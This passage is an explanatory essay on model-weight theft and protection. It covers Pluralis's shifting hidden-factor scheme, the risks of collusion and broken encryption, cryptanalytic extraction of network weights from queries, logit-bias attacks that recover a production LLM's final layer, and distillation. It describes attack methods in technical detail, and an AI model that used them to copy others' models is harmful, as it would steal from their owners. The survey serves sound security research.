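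### Shards that stop fitting together

Pluralis Research has a much cheaper method that covers the whole model. Its founding essay, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024), proposes that people train large models together on their own machines, with each contributor owning a share of the result and earning money when others use it. Nobody would have to pay if one contributor could assemble a full set of weights, so the network has to prevent that.

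Pluralis divides the layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. This would not prevent copying on its own, because a participant who kept leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually see every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the risk. If a network with 20 stages and ten machines per stage assigns stages at random, an attacker who controls one machine in every thousand has a 99.9 per cent chance of having seen all 20 stages after 1,000 rounds.

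Their answer is to keep changing the weights so that pieces from different times do not fit together. In a two-layer network, for example, the first layer might multiply its input by 4 and the second might multiply the result by 3, so the whole network multiplies by 12. The machines holding the layers share a hidden factor of 2. The first doubles its weight to 8, the second halves its weight to 1.5, and both delete the factor. Later they change the weights again, bringing the total hidden factor to 5.

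| | First layer | Second layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Hidden factor of 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Hidden factor of 5 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| First layer from the earlier time, second from the later | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The network always gives the right answer, but someone who copied the first layer early and the second layer late has a network that multiplies by 4.8. To repair it, they would need to know that the factor had changed by 2.5 between the two copies.

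In a real model the hidden factor is a large table of random numbers rather than a single number, which would be easy to find. For one of the models Long and colleagues tested, the table is 2,048 by 2,048. The first machine multiplies its outgoing weights by the table and the second multiplies its incoming weights by the table's inverse, so the two cancel out. Modern language models also pass a copy of each layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. This forces some weights in every stage to depend on the hidden tables on both sides, so a thief can't match up the stages two at a time.

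A machine has the table from the latest change it took part in, so it can connect weights from two neighbouring times. The network therefore makes new machines wait before joining. By the paper's formula, the attacker from the earlier example would then need to see all 20 stages within three consecutive rounds. The chance of that happening at some point in 1,000 rounds is less than one in 10²⁷.

Long and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. But when the researchers applied the changes directly to low-precision weights, rounding errors built up and eventually made the models unusable. They fixed this by storing a more precise copy on disk, applying each change to that copy and then rounding it again. With a change every 30 seconds,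 the method added about 3 per cent to the model's response time, 0.1 per cent to the network traffic and 10 per cent to the memory needed.

Training also worked, at least on three sizes of the older model GPT-2. With the type of table that the researchers recommend, the final loss was within 0.01 of normal and training took 1.6 per cent longer. The method does not work with Adam, a very widely used training procedure, because Adam keeps a running average of squared slopes, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs needed to convert the average after a change.

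All these tests ran on a single machine that simulated a network. A real network would have slow connections, participants who drop out, and attackers who look for clues in the timing of messages.

### What the 60 per cent figure means

The researchers also tested what a thief could do with a complete set of shards from different times. They applied different hidden tables to the layers of a one-billion-weight Llama model, so that no layer fitted the next, and joined the layers together. The combined model predicted text about as badly as a network with random weights. They then trained it on ordinary web text until it reached a set level of accuracy. This took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch.

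A thief using this method would therefore save at most 40 per cent of the training cost, even with every weight in the model. If the same proportions held for a training run that cost $100 million, the thief would still have to spend at least $60 million. That should deter most individual participants, but it would not deter a state or a large rival company, which might still find the saving worthwhile.

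The figure also falls short of what Pluralis first promised. In his 2024 essay, Long wrote that extracting a usable model would take more computing power than training it, which would put the figure above 100 per cent. The later paper sets a lower standard, suggesting that even a tenth of the computing power used in the original training would probably be out of reach for an attacker.

More importantly, the 60 per cent figure comes from one attack on one small model. It is not a proven minimum, and a better attack could require less. Long and colleagues describe one that would bring the figure close to zero. If an attacker saw how the network processed the same input at both times, they could compare the results and calculate the missing table, just as someone who knew that the two-layer network should turn 1 into 12 could work out the missing 2.5. The researchers consider this impractical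 and easy to prevent, because the attacker would have to get identical inputs through the network at the right moments.

Other attackers might have an easier task than the one in the experiment, where every boundary between layers was mismatched. A group of participants might hold several neighbouring stages from the same time and have only a few mismatches to repair. The researchers trained the stitched model on general web text, but a thief who was also a customer could train it on the protected model's answers, which might be faster. Nobody seems to have measured how much either advantage would help, or whether the figure rises or falls for models a thousand times larger.

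The method also has a safety drawback. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody can extract the weights, nobody can inspect them or easily shut the model down, which could help people who want to run harmful AI services. Goertzel wants a network that is hard to steal so that dangerous people can't misuse it, but this would also protect a dangerous network from the authorities.

### Colluders, logs and broken codes

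Both approaches fail if enough participants work together. In secret sharing, any group with at least a set number of shares can rebuild the secret. With Pluralis's method, how large a group must be depends on how many machines run each stage. In the earlier example, the network has 20 stages and ten machines per stage, with stages assigned at random. A group that controls 1 per cent of the machines has almost no chance of holding all 20 stages at once. A group that controls a third of them has a 98 per cent chance of holding any given stage and about a 70 per cent chance of holding all 20.

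So a large majority of honest participants may not be enough to prevent copying. With only one machine per stage, the same group's chance of getting a full set of weights would fall to about one in 3.5 billion, but the network would stop whenever a machine dropped out. Members of the group would not need to plan ahead, because the network can instruct participants to delete old weights but can't check that they have, and a full set of copies from the same moment will always fit together.

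A single breach can also expose several participants' pieces without any of them intending it. The Fireworks attackers reached the company's machines through a cloud provider, so ten participants who all rent from the same provider may be little safer than one participant. When a network splits a secret ten ways, the number of independent owners and suppliers matters more than the number of machines.

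Leaks from ordinary software may be a bigger risk than deliberate collusion. Goertzel's warning about a debugging log also applies to backups, crash reports and test copies. The weights can leak even before the network is running, because if a developer trains a controller normally and splits it up afterwards, a readable copy has already existed on at least one machine. This is another reason Goertzel would have to put the learning under slow cryptography too. Pluralis splits its models during training, so it avoids this problem with less computation.

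Some of this protection depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Secret sharing itself does not need this assumption. A thief with too few shares cannot work out the secret, even with unlimited computing power, because those shares are consistent with every possible secret. But the shares have to travel between machines over encrypted links, and the machines use digital signatures to verify who sent each message. Many systems also use ciphers to stretch a short random number into a long supply of masks. The encryption, signatures and ciphers are secure only if the assumption holds.

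AI has recently made some of those assumptions look less secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will not publish their methods. Both plan to switch their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027.

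A network like Goertzel's could make the same switch, but cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers can also have flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme of this kind. The model also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

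Changing the encryption would not protect anything that had already been sent. Someone who recorded all the shares of a controller as they crossed the network could add them up to recover it if they later broke the old encryption. Giving the machines new shares would not help, because the recorded set would still be complete. Pluralis's method has a similar weakness, since neighbouring machines send each other the hidden tables. An eavesdropper who could read those messages would know how to make old shards fit together.

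### Answers leave the network

Even if all these protections worked perfectly, the network would still have to give people readable answers. A customer can save those answers and train another model on them, whether the original weights are in one file or a thousand encrypted pieces. Long recognised this in 2024, when he described theft from a shared network as a more complex form of distillation in which the attacker may also have some of the shards.

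Companies that keep all their weights private already face distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies said that six Chinese AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

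## Working out the weights from a model's answers

Most copiers use a model's answers to train another model, but sometimes the answers are enough to calculate the weights. The network with weights (2, 1, 2, 1), which spreads each of its two memories over all four weights, is easy to copy this way. Its answer to the question (1, 0, 0, 0) is 2, because the zeros cancel every weight except the first. Three more questions, each with the 1 in a different place, give the other weights. If the network also added a fixed offset to every answer, its answer to a fifth question, (0, 0, 0, 0), would be that offset.

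Each answer to a question, usually called a query, gives one equation in the unknown weights. A linear model with *d* inputs and an offset therefore takes *d* + 1 queries, and any queries will do as long as each adds new information. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on logistic regression, a common technique that turns a weighted sum into a probability with a fixed formula. They reversed the formula to recover the sum and then solved the equations. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, copying one of these models would have cost less than ten cents.

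They also copied small neural networks with 20 hidden neurons. A hidden layer makes the equations much harder to solve, so they used gradient descent to find weights that fitted the answers. For a network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But this search can settle on different weights that fit almost as well, so it is closer to distillation than to recovering the original weights.

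### Finding the bends

A more exact method works on networks that replace negative numbers with zero, a rule known as ReLU. Take a single neuron with one input:

*f*(*x*) = 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4) + 5

The output stays at 5 until *x* reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every increase of 1. An attacker who sees only outputs can find that bend quickly. Two queries close together near *x* = 0 give an output of 5 and a slope of 0. Two more near *x* = 5 give an output of 23 and a slope of 6. If there is only one bend between those points, it must be where the two straight lines meet, at *x* = 2. A query at *x* = 2 returns 5, as predicted, which confirms the bend's location. Jagielski and colleagues introduced this shortcut to replace a slower search that repeatedly halved the range.

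The change in slope, 6, is the neuron's incoming weight of 2 multiplied by its outgoing weight of 3. The attacker cannot separate the two weights but doesn't need to, because 6 × max(0, *x* − 2) + 5 is the same function. With several inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each one. If it is 6 for one input and 24 for another, the second incoming weight is four times the size of the first. The attacker then uses further queries to find out whether the weights are positive or negative, and on which side of the bend the neuron is active.

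Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate what it passes on and start on the second. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared this to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose their own inputs, but nobody designs neural networks to do so. The researchers recovered a network of 100,000 weights in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

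That network had only one hidden layer, and deeper networks have proved much harder to attack. Bends from every layer appear in the same output, so the attacker has to work out which layer each one belongs to. Small errors in one layer also cause larger errors in the next. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) greatly sped up the search for plus and minus signs, and reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. But *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that those experiments started from the correct sizes of the weights and recovered only the signs. In practice, attacks had almost always failed after the third hidden layer.

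Liu and colleagues then recovered most of two networks with eight hidden layers from their outputs alone. Each layer had only eight neurons, but the smaller network still took about 300 million queries. When they doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

They recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that affect the smaller network's output, yet for about a quarter of possible inputs the network used at least one weight they had missed. This gives some support to the idea that an incomplete copy of a network is a poor one, but training can repair such gaps. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues, a copy agreed with the original only 80 per cent of the time because of errors in the recovered weights. They kept most of those weights and retrained the rest on the original's answers, which raised agreement to 99.75 per cent.

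### When the answer is only a label

These attacks all relied on detailed numerical outputs to find bends. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists five levels of detail that a service might offer, from raw scores for every option down to a single label, such as "cat". According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), an attacker who sees only the label can't measure slopes and so can't find bends in the output directly.

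The attacker can still find the border between two labels, where a tiny change to the input flips the answer from "cat" to "dog". In a ReLU network this border consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used those bends to copy networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98 per cent of test inputs, though these were random noise rather than pictures.

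Working out the weights took a very large number of queries for such small networks. Each network with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries, and each with six took about 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, 106 billion would take more than three years.

| Source | Year | What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2016 | Probabilities | 1 of 20 neurons | 2,225 | 11,125 |
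| Jagielski and colleagues | 2019 | Raw scores | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2020 | Raw scores | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Raw scores | 8 of 8 neurons | 6,800 | 300 million |
| Ito and colleagues | 2026 | Label only | 6 of 16 neurons | 14,000 | 106 billion |

The attacks also generally need a network that calculates with 64-bit numbers, while many models now use 16 bits or fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the attacks would not work on the larger image networks it studies. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even with access to the network's internal values. They did much better with a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting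 them to zero.

Attackers used to need the layout of an image network before they could recover its weights. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked out the layout of several small image networks from the same queries used to recover the weights, with only a few extra.

Sharding and multiparty computation do not stop these attacks, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. Goertzel's controller would have some protection because it outputs only a label, the machine that should receive a question, and attacks that see only labels need by far the most queries. Outsiders would also struggle to feed the controller the finely tuned inputs that these attacks require. But the controller would have to be small, and the only networks anyone has fully recovered are small.

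### The last layer of a language model

Attacks that look for sharp bends in a network's output do not carry over to large language models. An attacker can't change a token by a millionth to measure a slope, and most of these models use smooth activation functions, which produce no sharp bends. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with the final layer, which produces the logits.

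In a toy language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, the last hidden layer holds just one number, and the final layer multiplies it by 2, 1 and −1 to get the three logits. A prompt that makes the hidden number 1 gives logits of (2, 1, −1), one that makes it 3 gives (6, 3, −3), and one that makes it −2 gives (−4, −2, 2). The logits are always a multiple of (2, 1, −1).

Someone who collects a few of these answers can tell that the hidden layer is only one number wide. They also learn the weights of the final layer, except for their overall scale, because doubling the weights to 4, 2 and −2 and halving the hidden numbers would give the same logits.

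If the hidden layer held two numbers, any two answers pointing in different directions could be combined to produce all the others. For example, if a model gave (2, 1, −1) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1) for another, a later answer of (2, 2, 0) would add nothing new because it is their sum. In a model with 2,048 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of tens of thousands, the first 2,048 answers will normally each add something new, and every later answer will be a combination of them. Rounding errors make this slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in how much each extra direction contributed. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with 2,048 hidden numbers, the drop came at about 2,047.

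The same calculation also gives the final layer's weights. The attacker is left with an unknown 2,048 by 2,048 table that mixes the hidden numbers together, rather than an unknown scale.

Commercial services did not show customers all the logits, but several showed the logarithms of the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, beside one that was already there. A token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. After subtracting the bias, the researchers could combine the results to recover the logits for the whole vocabulary, up to a shared constant. With 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 queries for one prompt. The researchers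 also found a way to make a single query cover several prompts.

The researchers tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, were 1,024 and 2,048 wide, which OpenAI had never confirmed publicly. Recovering the entire final layers of these two models cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the full final layers of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not extract them.

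The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it is a table of 4,096 by 32,000 numbers, about 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion version, it is about 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer on its own and no obvious way to recover the weights of the layer beneath it.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers warned them. The paper suggests several defences. One is to refuse requests that both use a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities. This would make the attack about ten times more expensive but would not stop it, because a customer can also find a logit by adjusting the bias until a different token comes first. Removing the logit bias option would block this attack, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping output to a required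 format.

Some services now give customers few or no token probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude as giving none, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as giving them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

### Predicting the logits without the weights

A copier who can predict a model's logits does not need its weights. Suppose a table has a row for every prompt, a column for every possible continuation, and a score in each cell. If every row is a multiple of (2, 1, −1), someone who sees a 6 at the start of a new row can fill in the 3 and the −3 without querying the model. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. The lower the rank, the fewer cells a copier has to look up.

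The width of the final layer limits the rank only when each column is a single next token. In 2025, Golowich and colleagues showed that tables covering longer continuations also have approximately low rank in real language models. They then proved that an algorithm can learn any model with this property from queries in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) summarise both results in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*.

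This counts against the claim that widely spread knowledge resists copying, because a model can store what it knows across billions of weights and still behave regularly enough for someone to learn its behaviour from the outside. But a polynomial-time method can take far too long in practice, and the proof assumes that the copier sees the probability of every token, which commercial services rarely show.

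Nie and colleagues calculated how much a copier can learn from the top *K* scores alone. Take the logits (2, 1, −1) again and suppose that the service shows only the top two. The third logit could be anything up to 1, because otherwise it would have been in the top two. If it were 1, the hidden token's probability would be

*e*¹ / (*e*² + *e*¹ + *e*¹) ≈ 0.21

If it were extremely low, the probability would be almost zero. So the copier knows only that the probability is between 0 and 21 per cent, when it is really 3.5 per cent. In general, if the service shows *K* tokens out of a vocabulary of *V*, the hidden tokens' total probability can be as high as

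*U* = (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ / (*Z* + (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ)

where τ is the lowest logit shown and *Z* is the sum of *e* raised to each of the logits shown. A real vocabulary has so many hidden tokens that *U* is usually large, even when each of them is unlikely. For a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936, the average was 0.908 with the top 20 shown and still 0.809 with the top 100.

That calculation assumes the service returns raw scores. Many services return probabilities instead, and then the copier can add up the ones shown and subtract the total from 100 per cent to find what remains for the hidden tokens. In the three-token example, the top two have probabilities of 70.5 and 26 per cent, which leaves 3.5 per cent for the third. With a larger vocabulary, the copier would know the hidden tokens' total but not each token's share. For the small model, that total averaged only 17.6 per cent with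 the top 20 tokens shown, so a service that hides most of its vocabulary may still reveal most of the probability.

### Networks that are hard to learn

Other proofs show that some networks are practically impossible to copy by querying them. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that work like a password check. One with 30 hidden neurons can return zero unless ten particular pixels in the image have the right values. If each pixel can take 256 values, only about one image in 10²⁴ gets a different response. An attacker may need about 10²⁴ queries to find one, and until then can't distinguish the network from one that always returns zero.

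They also proved that checking whether two networks always give the same answers is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of other hard problems. They cite a proof about learning methods that use their data only through averages, as many do, including gradient descent. To copy a deep network with random weights, these methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

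None of these proofs assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The password argument counts queries, so no faster algorithm can weaken it. The result about random networks counts examples and holds for any method that uses only averages. The proof about comparing two networks rules out a fast method only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. It also covers only the hardest cases, so many pairs of networks may be easy to compare.

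A network could also implement a cipher, with the key stored in its weights. Copying that network from its answers would mean breaking the cipher, so the difficulty would depend on how secure the cipher is.

These proofs don't contradict the finding that language models can be learned from queries, because they concern networks that somebody designed to be hard to learn or filled with random numbers. Training seems to produce more regular networks. A developer could still give a language model an odd response to one secret ten-token phrase, which would work like a password. A vocabulary the size of MiniMax-M2's allows more than 10⁵³ such phrases, so a copier would almost certainly never find the right one. The copy's fidelity would be imperfect, but it could be just as good as the original at biology or programming.

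### Skill without the weights

Nobody has recovered the full weights of a large language model from its answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical for models with billions of weights, and the largest network anyone has fully recovered is thousands of times smaller. Size therefore protects a model against this kind of copying, whereas it only lengthens the download when someone copies the files. Much of the protection, though, comes from depth, smooth activation functions and limited outputs rather than from how widely the network spreads its knowledge.

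Someone who only wants to copy a model's skill can usually do so without its exact weights, as Nie and colleagues found when they compared different kinds of access. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 4 to 44.6 per cent, then tried to pass that improvement on to copies of the untrained version. Training a copy on the top scores for the tokens in the mathematics prompts recovered 12 per cent of the gain. Training on the full set of logits recovered 56 per cent, even though the copy's probabilities ended up almost identical to the trained model's by the researchers' measure. Training on the trained model's written solutions recovered 96 per cent, enough for a score of about 43.

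The experiment used one small model and one subject, and the students had the advantage of the same starting weights as the teacher. Even so, access to ordinary text was the most useful, and a service has to show that text to its customers.

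## How distillation trains one model on another's outputs

In distillation, the method that taught Nie and colleagues' students mathematics, the copier first chooses a set of prompts, such as textbook questions or samples of web text, and saves the teacher's output for each one. The student then processes the same prompts, and gradient descent brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. In ordinary training, the target comes from a person or from existing text rather than from another model. (The teacher can also be several models whose outputs the copier combines.)

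### What a teacher's wrong answers reveal

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard formula. They noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain a lot of information that is missing from a human-written label, which contains only the right answer. For example, a network classifying a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but it will give "carrot" a far smaller one.

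Suppose the teacher's logits for the photograph are 4 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The last two are small, so they have little influence on training. To give them more, Hinton and his co-authors divide every logit *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

probability of option *i* = *e*^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / (sum of *e*^(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all options *j*)

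| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label written by a person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's probabilities, temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A higher temperature narrows the gaps between probabilities without changing their order. This matters most when the teacher is nearly certain. A network that recognises handwritten digits might give one 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the 3 becomes half as likely as the 2, and the 7 about a third as likely. For another 2, the 7 might be more likely than the 3. The student can therefore learn which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

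During training the student uses the same temperature as the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, the loss for one example is

loss = −*T*² × (sum of *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ* over all options *i*)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The factor *T*² makes up for the fact that the slopes shrink by roughly that amount as the temperature rises.

Two students might both give "car" a probability of 0.87. One has the teacher's logits, (4, 2, 0) for car, garbage truck and carrot. The other has (4, 0, 2), so it rates a carrot as likelier than a garbage truck. If the developer trains them on the label alone, both have a loss of 0.14. If the developer uses the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2, the loss is 3.33 for the student that matches the teacher and 3.95 for the other, and gradient descent will correct the mistake.

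After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1. A developer who knows the right answers can also add the ordinary loss during training, with a low weight. Hinton and colleagues found that this helps, because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it is better for its errors to lean towards the right answer.

In an experiment with a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained normally, but only 74 when trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

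They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and most of its errors came from a single number that biased it much too strongly against answering "3". Once they corrected that number, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's estimates of how much other digits resembled one. So a company that refuses to answer questions on a sensitive topic may still reveal some of what its model knows about that topic, at least if it shows customers the full probabilities.

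### Learning from text alone

Most commercial services show only text, so the copier has to treat each token the teacher wrote as the right answer. Over many answers, this is nearly equivalent to training on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher saw the BMW 100 times and sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would write "car" about 87 times, "garbage truck" about 12 times and "carrot" once or twice. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that training on sampled text has the same goal, on average, as training on the probabilities.

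A student needs many more answers to learn from text than from tables of probabilities. An option with a one-in-a-million probability appears in about one of every million text answers, whereas a table of probabilities shows it every time. The student that recognised 3s without having seen one could hardly have learned to do so from text.

Training on text has its own advantage when the teacher writes out its working, because the student can learn the intermediate steps. A 500-token solution gives it 500 targets to match. The article describes a model with eight billion weights that scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils, after training on 400,000 prompts and a larger model's answers to them. Progress slowed after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, and Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70 per cent this way would take about two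 million. According to the article, a student can also pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from the teacher's text sees only the situations the teacher gets into. The article compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner needs help. Small errors also build up. If, on average, one in every 100 tokens the student writes is something the teacher never would have written, the student has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-token answer without an error. After an error, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training.

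In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it. For every token, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point. The grade is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were simple arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong lines of thought got the worst grades. The final answer was also wrong, but it wasn't marked down because it followed predictably from the text before it.

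Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, also has the student make its own attempts, but it typically gives each attempt a single score. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), AI companies that use on-policy distillation all justify it by the feedback it gives on every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on the same eight-billion-weight model, which had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

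Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further training on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation raised the score from 60 to 70 per cent with a ninth of the computation if the teacher's text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write it. Both figures assume that further training would need two million prompts, an estimate that nobody tested with a full run.

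A faster version of this method may work even better. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each student write one batch of attempts before training and reused that batch throughout, so the teacher had to grade it only once. This was more accurate than the standard method in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair, the student had four billion weights and initially averaged 18.3 per cent on contest mathematics. The standard method raised its score to 44.9 per cent, and the faster version raised it to 57.4 per cent. The teacher scored 62.1 per cent.

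The standard method did relatively well only when the two models' predictions of likely tokens already matched closely. Zhao and colleagues think that in other pairs, the student's new attempts grow longer and drift into text the teacher would never produce, which makes the grades less useful.

On-policy distillation is of limited use to someone copying a commercial model, because the service would have to reveal the probabilities its model assigns to the student's words. How much worse the copier does with only the teacher's text depends partly on the loss function used in training. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained students with one billion weights on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent when students trained on their own attempts and 73 per cent when they trained on the teacher's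 text.

They also compared two kinds of loss. The first, like ordinary training on a teacher's text, penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. With this loss, accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 per cent regardless of the text's source. The second, which on-policy distillation usually uses, penalises a student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With this loss, accuracy ranged from 35 to 72 per cent and was higher when students trained on their own attempts.

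This may explain why Zhao and colleagues, who used the second kind of loss, got worse results from teachers' text in the two pairs where they tried it. Learning from their own attempts did have one clear benefit for the students in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, who did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

### How many examples a copier needs

A student model can learn from far fewer examples than its teacher did. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) explains why by defining PAC-distillation. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory in which a learner gets random inputs with the right answers and must find a rule that fits them. In PAC-distillation, the distiller gets random inputs and a complete trained model.

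Let *F* be a class of possible teachers and *G* a class of possible students. An algorithm distils *F* into *G* with *n* examples if, given any teacher in *F* and *n* random inputs, it produces a student in *G* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. This must hold for any distribution of inputs.

The main result applies when the students in *G* can match the teachers in *F* as closely as anyone likes. The number of examples needed is then at most

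*n* = ln(1/δ) / ε

rounded up. To be 99 per cent sure of at least 99 per cent agreement, the distiller needs 461 examples. The size of the teacher does not appear in the formula.

The distiller needs so few examples because it can already work out the teacher's answer to every question, and uses the examples only to find out which questions come up in practice. In the proof, the distiller lists every possible question, notes how far down the list the examples reach and picks a student that matches the teacher exactly up to that point. If the questions further down made up more than 1 per cent of those asked in practice, the chance of 461 random examples missing them all would be less than 0.99⁴⁶¹, which is just under 1 per cent.

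The theorem is less relevant to theft than it may seem. It covers how many examples distillation needs but not how much computing time, and finding the right student could take an impractical amount. It also assumes that the distiller has the teacher's weights, which a customer does not. If no student in *G* can match the teacher, finding the best one may take a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

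Boix-Adserà also discusses a case that does apply to customers. Suppose a network takes 1,000 yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only five of them. Computer scientists believe that finding those five from random examples that contain some errors takes on the order of 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, steps. A customer who can choose the questions can find them by asking a few hundred.

The customer starts with two questions that get different answers, then asks a third with half of the differing inputs switched. The new answer shows which half to search next, and after about ten questions only one input is left. Once the customer has found all five inputs, a table of the answers to their 32 possible combinations is a complete copy. This works for any design of network, however many neurons do the calculation.

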